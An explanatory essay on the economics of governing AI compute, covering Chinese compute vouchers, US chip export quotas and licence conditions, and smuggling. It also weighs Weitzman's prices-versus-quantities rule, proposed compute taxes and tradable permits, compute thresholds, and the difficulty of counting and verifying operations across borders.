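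Chinese cities subsidise buyers with compute vouchers. Under measures adopted in late 2024, for instance, Shenzhen pays up to half of a company's bill for renting chips to train large models, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan. The company still chooses its supplier and decides when to run its jobs.

The effect of a compute voucher depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose a city has 100 chips, all in use at $2 an hour, and the government starts paying half of everyone's rent. Users can now afford $4, so they bid the rent up to $4. They still pay $2 themselves, no extra work gets done, and the whole subsidy goes to the owners of the chips. If only start-ups receive the voucher, some chips move to them from other users, as the government may have intended, but the rent still rises for everyone else.

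When chips are idle, a voucher can bring them into use without displacing anyone. If 40 of the 100 chips have no customers at $2 and a start-up can afford only $1, a $1 voucher lets it rent a chip that would have earned nothing. In the planner's calculation, the shadow price of an idle chip is zero, so using it costs only electricity and wear.

India avoids the rise in rents by fixing prices with suppliers in advance. At a low fixed price, however, applicants may want more chips than are available, so officials have to choose who gets them. In 2025 they chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. The scheme therefore both subsidises buyers and assigns chips, and its officials have to judge projects, as NAIRR's do.

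### China's national computing network

China also tries to direct where data centres are built and which customers they serve. In February 2022 its government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight regional hubs that would move computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and power. Local governments then built many data centres, often before finding customers for them.

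Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centres were using only about 20% to 30% of their capacity, according to people familiar with the matter. This is an informal estimate, and usage probably differs widely between new centres in the west and busy ones near Shanghai. But it shows how state investment can leave chips idle in one place while companies elsewhere complain of a shortage.

China plans a network that would let customers use spare computing capacity anywhere in the country. Its industry ministry wants public computing centres to follow common standards by 2028, so that software can find a free chip and send a job there. This would bring China closer to central planning than vouchers do, because a scheduler would match jobs with chips instead of leaving customers to find capacity themselves.

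Two obstacles are mainly technical. The centres contain different makes of chip, and a program written for Nvidia's chips may need months of work before it runs well on Huawei's. Distance also slows the reply to each request. A training run can go to a remote province without much trouble, but a service that must answer customers at once may not be able to. Connecting idle chips will not make them valuable if they are too weak or too far away for the work people want done. Better forecasts before construction would have saved more money than improving the network can recover.

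### Country limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

Export quotas divide chips among countries. The broadest attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It put no limit on sales to buyers from 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo remained barred. Most of the world was in neither group and received a quota.

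BIS measured the quota in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,824 units. Each country in the middle group could have imported 790 million units from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally have approved licences until the country reached its limit and refused them after that.

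The rule contained several ways around the national limit:

- A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's quota.
- A company that met strict security conditions could apply for a limit of its own, which would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.
- A trusted cloud company based in the United States or a close ally could build in the middle group as long as it kept no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one of those countries and 25% in all of them together.

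The percentage limits favoured the biggest companies, because 7% of a very large fleet is still many chips. They would also have pushed countries without their own cloud companies towards American ones.

The rule put ten European Union members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle group with Switzerland, Israel and India. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

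The US Commerce Department continued to ration chip exports after withdrawing the Diffusion Rule. In November 2025 it authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Governments that had known their allocations in advance under the rule's formula now had to negotiate them.

### Conditions on chip sales to China

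Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. This was legally questionable because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

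Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers. An export licence therefore only caps trade, and the importing government may allow less.

In January 2026 BIS changed its policy for chips up to about the level of the more powerful H200. It would no longer presume that it should refuse a licence for China but would consider each case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the official text, sets conditions for approval:

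- The seller must show that American customers have enough supply.
- The total performance of the product's shipments to China must not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

The quota on Nvidia's H200 exports to China rises with its American sales, unlike the Diffusion Rule's fixed number. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 300,000 to China. This protects American buyers from losing their place in the queue, but 300,000 chips could still greatly increase Chinese developers' compute.

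The government also wanted 25% of the revenue. Because the chips come from Taiwan and enter the United States for testing, it could collect the money as an import tariff and avoid the ban on export taxes. A presidential proclamation introduced the tariff on 14 January 2026.

### The effects of a binding quota

A chip quota has no effect if a country's buyers want fewer chips than it allows. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 on the world market and a country's companies would buy 100,000 at that price, but the quota is 50,000. If the buyer of the 50,000th chip would pay up to $45,000, the local price can rise to that level. The $15,000 gap is the shadow price of one more unit of quota. Across all 50,000 chips, the gap is worth $750 million to whoever can buy them at the world price and then use them or resell them locally.

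A revenue share gives the Treasury part of that gain. If the seller charges $45,000 and pays 25% to the government, it keeps $33,750. That is still more than it would earn elsewhere, so it sells just as many chips. The share can reduce sales only if the local price is too low to cover it, which means it adds little to the security that the quota is supposed to provide.

The same price gap makes smuggling profitable. A smuggler who buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000 breaks even if officials seize one shipment in three. If a tighter quota raises the local price to $60,000, smuggling stays profitable until they seize half. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave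 few records. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Companies can also rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives full of training data, to build AI models on rented Nvidia chips. As long as renting is legal, few companies will pay much more to use a smuggled chip at home than to rent the same computing time in Malaysia. The quota then affects where chips are more than who uses them.

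Export rules have traditionally applied when goods cross a border, which a rented chip does not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS require licences for remote use too. Such a rule is harder to enforce than one on physical shipments, because the cloud company has to know who its customer really is, and a Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the government can later order a cloud company to cut off a customer, while it has no such control over a chip already in Shenzhen.

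Finally, people lobby for a share of the quota. The economist Anne Krueger showed in 1974, using import licences, that companies will spend real resources competing for the profits a quota creates. In the example, they could rationally spend up to $750 million on lawyers, consultants and political favours without producing any more chips. A published formula leaves less to lobby for once it is in force, although countries will fight over how it classifies them. With case-by-case licences, lobbying can continue over every shipment. Officials can use these licences to respond to new evidence about a buyer, but also to reward an ally for something unrelated to AI.

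### Security and its price

The argument for a quota is that chip sales can create an externality. A chipmaker that sells to a foreign military's supplier earns the full price, while other people bear the danger. The most dangerous buyers may also be willing to pay the most, as with restricted cyber capabilities.

How much security a chip export quota provides depends on whether the restricted country can replace the blocked chips with its own. If Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, blocking the sale of an H200 leaves China with one fewer chip. If they could make more but lack customers, an imported H200 partly replaces a Chinese chip, and blocking it gives Huawei a buyer and more money for its next design. In the short run, Chinese factories are more likely to be selling all they can make, because new chip factories take years to build. Over a decade, spare capacity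 becomes more plausible, so a quota is better at gaining time than at keeping a permanent lead.

Limits on chip exports also deprive sellers of revenue that would have paid for research, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 illustrates. They affect harmless buyers too. A cloud company in Warsaw that wanted several thousand H100s a year to analyse hospital scans would have shared Poland's quota with every other large buyer, even if nobody considered it a threat. A limit on the largest training runs would not have affected that company, but a limit on chips applies whatever they are used for.

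The main argument for the Diffusion Rule's limits on the middle group of countries was that chips might leak to China or that these countries' governments might build dangerous systems. Tracking chips after sale and inspecting data centres address leakage more directly than a national limit. A limit still helps when inspections fail, because a country allowed to import only 50,000 chips can lose at most 50,000. That protection matters most where enforcement is weakest, so it made little sense to apply the same limit to Switzerland and to countries with a record of diversion.

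## Caps, taxes and tradable permits for compute

Export quotas limit where chips go. A regulator could also limit how much computing developers do, by taxing each operation, giving every developer a fixed cap, or setting a total cap and issuing permits that developers can trade. All three are still proposals. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of the risks of language models, notes that tradable caps on FLOP need pilot projects to test whether they are feasible.

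In a made-up example, developers A and B each use 100 units of compute, and a regulator wants to cut the total to 140. Each developer drops its least useful work first, so each further unit costs it more to give up. Once A has given up *x* units, the next one costs it about *x* million dollars. After the same cut, the next unit costs B about 2*x* million dollars.

| Rule | A gives up | B gives up | Total cost in $ million |
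|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 70 units each | 30 | 30 | 1,350 |
| 140 tradable permits | 40 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Tax of $40 million per unit | 40 | 20 | 1,200 |

Under the fixed cap, giving up the last unit costs A $30 million and B $60 million. If the developers can trade, B will buy permits from A until giving up another unit would cost each of them $40 million. By then A has sold ten permits for $400 million and lost work worth $350 million, while B has paid $400 million to keep work worth $500 million. The total stays at 140, and the two developers together are $150 million better off.

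A tax of $40 million per unit leads to the same cuts, but the developers also owe $5.6 billion on the 140 units they still use, which they would not owe if they received the permits free.

To set this tax, the regulator has to know the developers' costs. If their costs are twice what it expects, a tax of $40 million will make them give up only 30 units instead of 60. With 140 permits, they will still give up 60, but at twice the expected cost. The regulator therefore has to accept uncertainty about either the amount of compute or the cost.

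### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which of these uncertainties does less damage. The quantity in his model is something desirable, so he wrote about clean air instead of pollution. For AI, it is the compute that developers give up. His result is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

- Δ is the advantage of the best price over the best fixed quantity, measured in expected benefits minus costs. If Δ is positive, the regulator should use a price. If it is negative, a quantity is better.
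- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which means the average of the squared error.
- *C*″ is the amount by which marginal cost rises with each further unit given up.
- *B*″ is the change in marginal benefit with each further unit given up. It is negative, because the first cuts prevent the most harm.

Let σ² be 4 and *C*″ be 1. If *B*″ is −0.5, Δ is 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1, so a tax is better. If *B*″ is −3, Δ is 4 × (−2) / 2 = −4, so a cap is better.

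Suppose a regulator plans to cut compute to the point where giving up the last unit costs developers 10 and prevents harm worth 10. It can either order that cut or set a tax of 10 per unit. If giving up the last unit actually costs 12, developers facing the tax will stop two units short of the planned cut, where the marginal cost is 10. They save about 11 on each of those two units, or 22 in total.

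If *B*″ is −0.5, the harm from those two units rises from 10 to 11 per unit and totals 21, so the tax does better than the order by 1. If *B*″ is −3, the harm rises from 10 to 16 per unit and totals 26, so the tax does worse by 4. The results are the same if the last unit costs 8 instead of 12, because developers then cut two units too many. An error of 2 in either direction has a variance of 4.

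A cap is better when harm increases steeply with compute, and a tax is better when each extra unit does about the same harm. Weitzman gave the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A price per flight might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous, or more than the rescue can use. Ordering a fixed number from each airline would be safer, even if some could fly more cheaply than others.

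A tax suits carbon pollution from data centres, since another kilowatt-hour from the same power station adds about as much carbon as the last one. If training runs become dangerous above a certain size, a cap on size is better, because the marginal harm rises steeply around that point.

### Where the rule can mislead

The argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. Suppose a disaster becomes certain at some level between 100 and 200 units of compute, and every level in that range is equally likely. Each extra unit in the range then raises expected harm by 1% of the harm the disaster would do. Expected marginal harm is constant, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favours a tax, even though the actual harm jumps at a single level. A regulator that cares about the worst case more than the average may still prefer a cap.

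Weitzman also assumed that errors about costs are independent of errors about benefits. This is doubtful for AI, because a breakthrough that makes compute more valuable to developers may also make it more dangerous. A tax would then permit extra compute just when it had become more dangerous. In the example where *B*″ is −0.5, suppose the last unit given up costs developers 12 and also prevents harm worth 12. Developers still give up two units fewer under the tax, which saves them 22, but those units now do harm worth 25, so the tax's advantage of 1 becomes a disadvantage of 3.

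The model also requires smooth cost and benefit curves. Weitzman warned that without them, there may be no price that leads to a particular quantity. This could happen with training runs that cannot be divided. The choice between a tax and a cap matters less if the regulator can correct either one every few weeks, because mistakes will not last long.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, argues that Weitzman's regulator needs too much information. Kang's regulator knows the average harm per unit but not who causes it, and seeks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Although it can choose any schedule of charges, the best policy is a simple ceiling on each user.

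For instance, suppose ten developers use equal amounts of compute and only one causes harm, at $10 million per unit. The average harm is then $1 million per unit, but a tax of that amount will not stop the harmful developer if a unit is worth $5 million to it, and the harmless developers will cut back needlessly. A ceiling would limit the harmful developer too. By Kang's reasoning, a uniform tax would be best if the regulator knew that the users who want compute most do less harm per unit. For AI the opposite seems more likely, because the developers of the strongest models are among those who will pay most.

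### Taxes on training and on tokens

Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed a tax on large training runs in a report for an AI governance hackathon. The tax would depend on the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), which largely determine how many operations a run needs. They would exempt small models. In their example, a tax rate that adds $1 billion to the cost of the original ChatGPT, about 200 times its training cost, adds very little to the cost of a model that detects skin cancer.

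One reader replied that harm from AI does not add up the way harm from carbon does. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage as one, but the first company to train a model at a new level of capability may add much more risk than later companies that train similar models. The reader also thought that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of reaching human-level AI first, so requiring them to get permission from an international body would be easier than finding the right tax.

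A tax can also address AI's effects on the economy. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing the tokens a model generates instead of the FLOP it uses. If a developer halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax on those tokens also falls by half, although they displace the same amount of human work. A token tax stays the same, so it is a better way to tax displaced work, but it would not cover a dangerous model that a company trained and kept to itself.

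### Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want AI companies to use less energy and smaller companies to have a better chance of competing. They would cap only inference for customers, because they fear that a cap on all compute would harm research. Each company that uses more than a set number of FLOP would receive free allowances every year:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *O*<sub>i</sub> × *B* × *C*<sub>i</sub>.

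*O*<sub>i</sub> is the company's output, measured in FLOP. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and *C*<sub>i</sub> is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations. A company that needs *E*<sub>i</sub> of power per FLOP can perform *A*<sub>i</sub> / *E*<sub>i</sub> operations. It may sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

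If two companies each perform 100 units of operations and the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per operation, each receives 90 allowances. A company that needs 0.8 units per operation uses 80 allowances and can sell 10. One that needs 1.2 would use 120, so it has to buy allowances, become more efficient or serve fewer requests.

Bornstein and Bedi argue mathematically that companies would use less compute. They assume that a company using *x* operations loses *x*<sup>−k</sup> from imperfect performance and pays *a* for each operation. Without a cap, its best choice is

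*x* = (*k* / *a*)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>.

With tradable allowances at a price of *b* per operation, every operation also costs the company an allowance that it could have sold. Its best choice becomes

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>,

which is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 to about 7.1.

The proof assumes the company's allowance is fixed, but in the allocation formula the allowance grows with the company's own use. If a company exactly meets the benchmark, each extra operation earns it an allowance for one more. This offsets the allowance it uses, so its best choice is again 10, as if there were no cap. If an efficient company earns allowances for 1.2 operations with each one it performs, its best choice is about 11.2, so it uses more compute than it would without a cap. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of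 basing output on a two-year average and adjusting it in steps of 15%. That would delay the effect but not remove it.

The formula rewards companies for using less energy per operation, but this may not reduce total energy use. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, while its total AI emissions kept rising because people used AI more. Lowering the benchmark each year would help only if it fell faster than use grew.

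The formula ties allowances to output to keep companies from moving abroad, a risk that Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage". In carbon markets, a steelmaker that has to buy permits may move to a country with laxer rules. Inference is easier to move than a steelworks, since a data centre abroad can answer many requests almost as quickly. Giving a company more allowances for doing more work at home removes its reason to leave, but also much of its reason to use less compute. A fixed free allowance would preserve the incentive to use less compute, but would give companies more reason to expand abroad instead of at home.

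Small companies might also gain less than Bornstein and Bedi hope. Only companies above the FLOP threshold would receive allowances, so a university group or a young start-up would have none to sell. Because the cap leaves out training and research, it would not apply to most of Anthropic's compute.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would instead limit the training runs that seem most dangerous. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, describes a system that would work like this:

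1. A regulator uses compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes.
2. It sets a total cap on compute for those runs and sells permits, for instance by auction.
3. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier, which is lower if its safeguards are better.
4. The developer needs enough permits to cover its compute times the multiplier, and can buy them from others or sell its surplus.
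5. The regulator audits runs at random and imposes larger penalties for repeated violations.

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it ranged from 0.5 for the strongest safeguards to 2 for the weakest, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the strongest and 4 × 10²⁶ with the weakest. At $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the permits would cost $100 million or $400 million. The developer would therefore be willing to pay up to $300 million to move from the weakest safeguards to the strongest.

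This scheme resembles the charge for expected harm that a planner would add to the price of a chip, because the multiplier stands for the harm per FLOP. It has the same weakness, since experts may disagree about a model's risk by far more than the factor of four between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. If every developer persuaded its evaluators to give it 0.5, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would allow 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training.

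Evaluators also cannot test a model before it is trained, so they can only examine the developer's plans, security and earlier models. A regulator could require permits at the highest multiplier first and return some after testing the finished model. Bornstein and Bedi mention a similar idea, a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period.

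Christoph relies on the example of the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. This shows that a badly designed market can survive and improve. It is unclear how much of the fall the market caused, since wind and solar power also became much cheaper over the same period. Setting the right cap could be harder for AI, because developers' compute is growing so quickly that a cap based on a forecast could soon be far too loose or far too tight.

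Christoph admits that compute is not the same as harm and that developers may split their work to stay below the threshold. He argues that an imperfect price is better than none, as with the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. His argument is plausible if the price makes developers safer, but less convincing if a low multiplier gives the public false confidence in a dangerous run.

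### Trading among a few large companies

A market for frontier training permits would have very few participants, compared with thousands in carbon markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) forecasts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier runs in the coming years, each only once or twice a year. With so few trades, nobody could be sure what a permit is worth, and one company could corner the market.

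Suppose there are ten permits, and a leading developer and its rival each need four for their next training run. If the leader buys seven, the remaining three are not enough for the rival. At $50 million each, the three extra permits cost the leader $150 million, which it will pay if being the only company with a new model is worth more. A limit of five permits per company would prevent this, and so would an expiry date if the rival could wait. But a limit also blocks some useful trades, and permits that expire soon make long projects risky.

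Trade can also concentrate compute in a single dangerous run. Suppose two developers each have a fixed cap of 50 units, and a training run becomes dangerous at 80. Neither can reach that level alone, but if they can trade, one can buy the other's permits and train a model with 100 units, even though the total stays the same. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows more generally that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Units of compute may not be, because the same amount may be more dangerous in one developer's hands than in another's, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it.

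Saving permits could have the same result, because a developer could use several years' worth on one huge run. Weitzman's *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* finds that, in a simple model of pollution control, the better of a fixed price and a fixed quantity always outperforms permits that companies can save for later or borrow from future years.

The regulator also has to choose who gets the permits first. The simplest free method, grandfathering, gives company *i* an amount

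*A*<sub>i</sub> = γ × *H*<sub>i</sub>,

where *H*<sub>i</sub> is its past use and γ is a fraction below 1. A developer that expects such a rule has a reason to run pointless jobs now to raise its future allowance. In the example with A and B, the 140 permits are worth $5.6 billion at the market price, and grandfathering would give all of that to existing companies. A new competitor would have to buy every permit from them.

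An auction gives the money to the government instead. Christoph would spend it on audits, testing facilities and research that benefits safety, in countries that lack them. Auctions also treat newcomers and incumbents alike, although a start-up with little cash may still be outbid. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances because a company that has to pay has more reason to leave. They point out that carbon markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea hand out free allowances, partly to keep companies from relocating.

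### A ceiling that nobody can pay to exceed

Under a tax or a permit system, a rich developer can always train a bigger model by paying more. An absolute ceiling prevents this. One draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. Signatories would review the limits at least once a year.

Bornstein and Bedi estimate that the largest training runs use close to 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the treaty's limit. The treaty would also forbid countries from possessing or using systems above the limit, so companies would have to withdraw most of the models they sell today. It makes no exception for a valuable medical model, even if every expert considers it harmless.

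A ceiling on each run is easier to supervise than a tax. Weitzman observed that it is sometimes hard to measure an amount continuously but easy to check whether it has passed a limit, and that this favours quantity limits over prices. Inspectors would only have to establish that a run was above 10²⁴ operations, while a tax collector would need to know by how much. A ceiling also creates no permits for anyone to buy up. But it does not limit total compute, so a company could legally train a thousand models just below it.

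Current laws use compute thresholds much more cautiously. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate them, among other duties. A 2023 American executive order also set a threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold should trigger closer examination rather than decide the outcome. Developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, regulators can verify it later, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. But compute does not reflect every risk, and abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

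*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and says that compute thresholds should not directly decide high-stakes questions, because compute is only a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. This objection applies to both an absolute ceiling and permits that depend on compute alone. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that tests may miss a dangerous ability and that a disaster could be irreversible, so it is better to forbid some harmless models. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the disaster is and how much people would lose without those models.

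### Counting the operations

Christoph considers compute easier to regulate than a model's abilities because cloud providers already record its use by the GPU-hour. But the number of operations in a GPU-hour varies, and chips in an inefficient cluster such as Colossus 1 may do far less work per hour than a rival's. A cap in GPU-hours would therefore penalise the less efficient company. Capping FLOP instead would require inspectors to know how efficiently each cluster ran.

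The draft treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Without a rule for converting between them, a developer could argue that little of its training counts.

There is also no agreed list of what counts as part of a training run. Most estimates cover only the final round of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The EU's rule also counts other work that improves the model, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Final runs use only a minority of research compute, so a cap on those runs alone would leave most of it uncapped.

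If the rules count only part of the compute used to develop a model, developers can move work into the part that isn't counted. A company could use a very large model to produce training data for a smaller one and report only the smaller model's training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close this loophole by counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system. The regulator would then have to divide shared work among models. If one set of experiments helped ten models, counting it in full for each would count the same compute ten times.

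Developers can also split a run. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could stop training at 0.9 × 10²⁶, transfer the model to a subsidiary and train it there for another 0.9 × 10²⁶. Sammet and Wale address this by counting all the data already used to train the model, no matter who used it. It is harder to catch a company that trains several smaller models separately and combines them, as another reader of their proposal pointed out. Sammet and Wale doubted that combining smaller models could produce very capable AI, because a model probably has to be large during training to learn complex tasks.

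One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that powerful AI systems now often combine several models with other software, and suggests using a company's yearly spending on AI or compute to decide whether the rules apply. Splitting a training run would then not help a company avoid the rules, though the company might still split itself into smaller ones. A flat tax on every computing operation would also remove the reason to split, but students and hospitals would have to pay it too.

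Inference is even harder to count. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules on compute were designed for training and mostly don't account for how companies run their models. A cap on inference for customers would have to clearly distinguish customers' requests from a company's own research, but the same model on the same chips may handle both.

### When each operation becomes more dangerous

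A tonne of carbon dioxide will do about the same damage next year as it does now, but the same amount of compute will probably train a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would, after three years, allow a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to halve the cap every nine months.

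A tax would weaken at the same rate. At $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would pay $100 million in tax on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, it could train an equally capable model with one-sixteenth of the compute and pay $6.25 million. Sammet and Wale considered a tax that rises very steeply near a dangerous model size. They preferred one proportional to the number of parameters, because it does less badly when the regulator misjudges that size. If a dangerous model suddenly needed half as many parameters, a proportional tax of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, while a steep one might almost disappear.

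Saved permits would become more dangerous over time. A developer that saved a permit for three years could use it to train a model that would need 16 permits today. The regulator could reduce the value of saved permits every few months, but the companies holding them would object.

Operations also differ in how much they add to a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that training o1 to reason probably took OpenAI less than 10% of the compute it had used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet the gain was large. Adding both kinds of training into one figure hides this difference. A regulator could give reasoning training a higher weight, but it would have to guess how much the next training method will improve a model's abilities.

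A cap can also speed up the search for better algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training and running its models. They welcome this because they want more efficiency, but for a regulator trying to slow dangerous capabilities, it means the cap loses some of its effect over time. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one does not offset limits on another. Enforcing such a halt would be much more intrusive than enforcing a compute cap, because a better algorithm can be small enough to send by email.

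### Enforcement across borders

A national cap or tax gives developers a reason to train abroad, much as Chinese engineers rented chips in Malaysia. A token tax is harder to avoid, because a government can charge it on sales to its residents wherever the chips are. To cap or tax training effectively, countries would have to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access to the newest chips could depend on joining a system of oversight. This gives countries a strong incentive to join while those chips are scarce and few countries can make them.

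Countries acting alone may also choose the wrong instrument. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the best choice for each jurisdiction still follows the 1974 formula if uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions, but each counts only its own benefits. In the example where *B*″ is −3, a cap is best for the world as a whole. A country that bears only a tenth of the harm has a *B*″ of −0.3, which gives a Δ of +1.4, so it would choose a tax. It would also set the tax too low, because it ignores the other nine-tenths of the harm.

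An agreement between countries requires them to check each other's compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute used for training and inference among the claims countries might verify. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking these amounts would be enough on its own. A country could report the right number of operations and still use them for a forbidden purpose.

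Inspectors also have to find hidden chips. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises a paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, puts the limit of enforcement at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents without active concealment. Smaller clusters could escape notice, and concealment might hide larger ones too. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than three days for one of 10²⁴. A hundred H100s could complete the smaller run in 290 days.

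A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to enforce than one of 10²⁶, and better algorithms would force countries to keep lowering the ceiling. A country could leave the draft treaty with six months' notice. If it had already bought chips for permitted uses, it could then legally start a very large training run.
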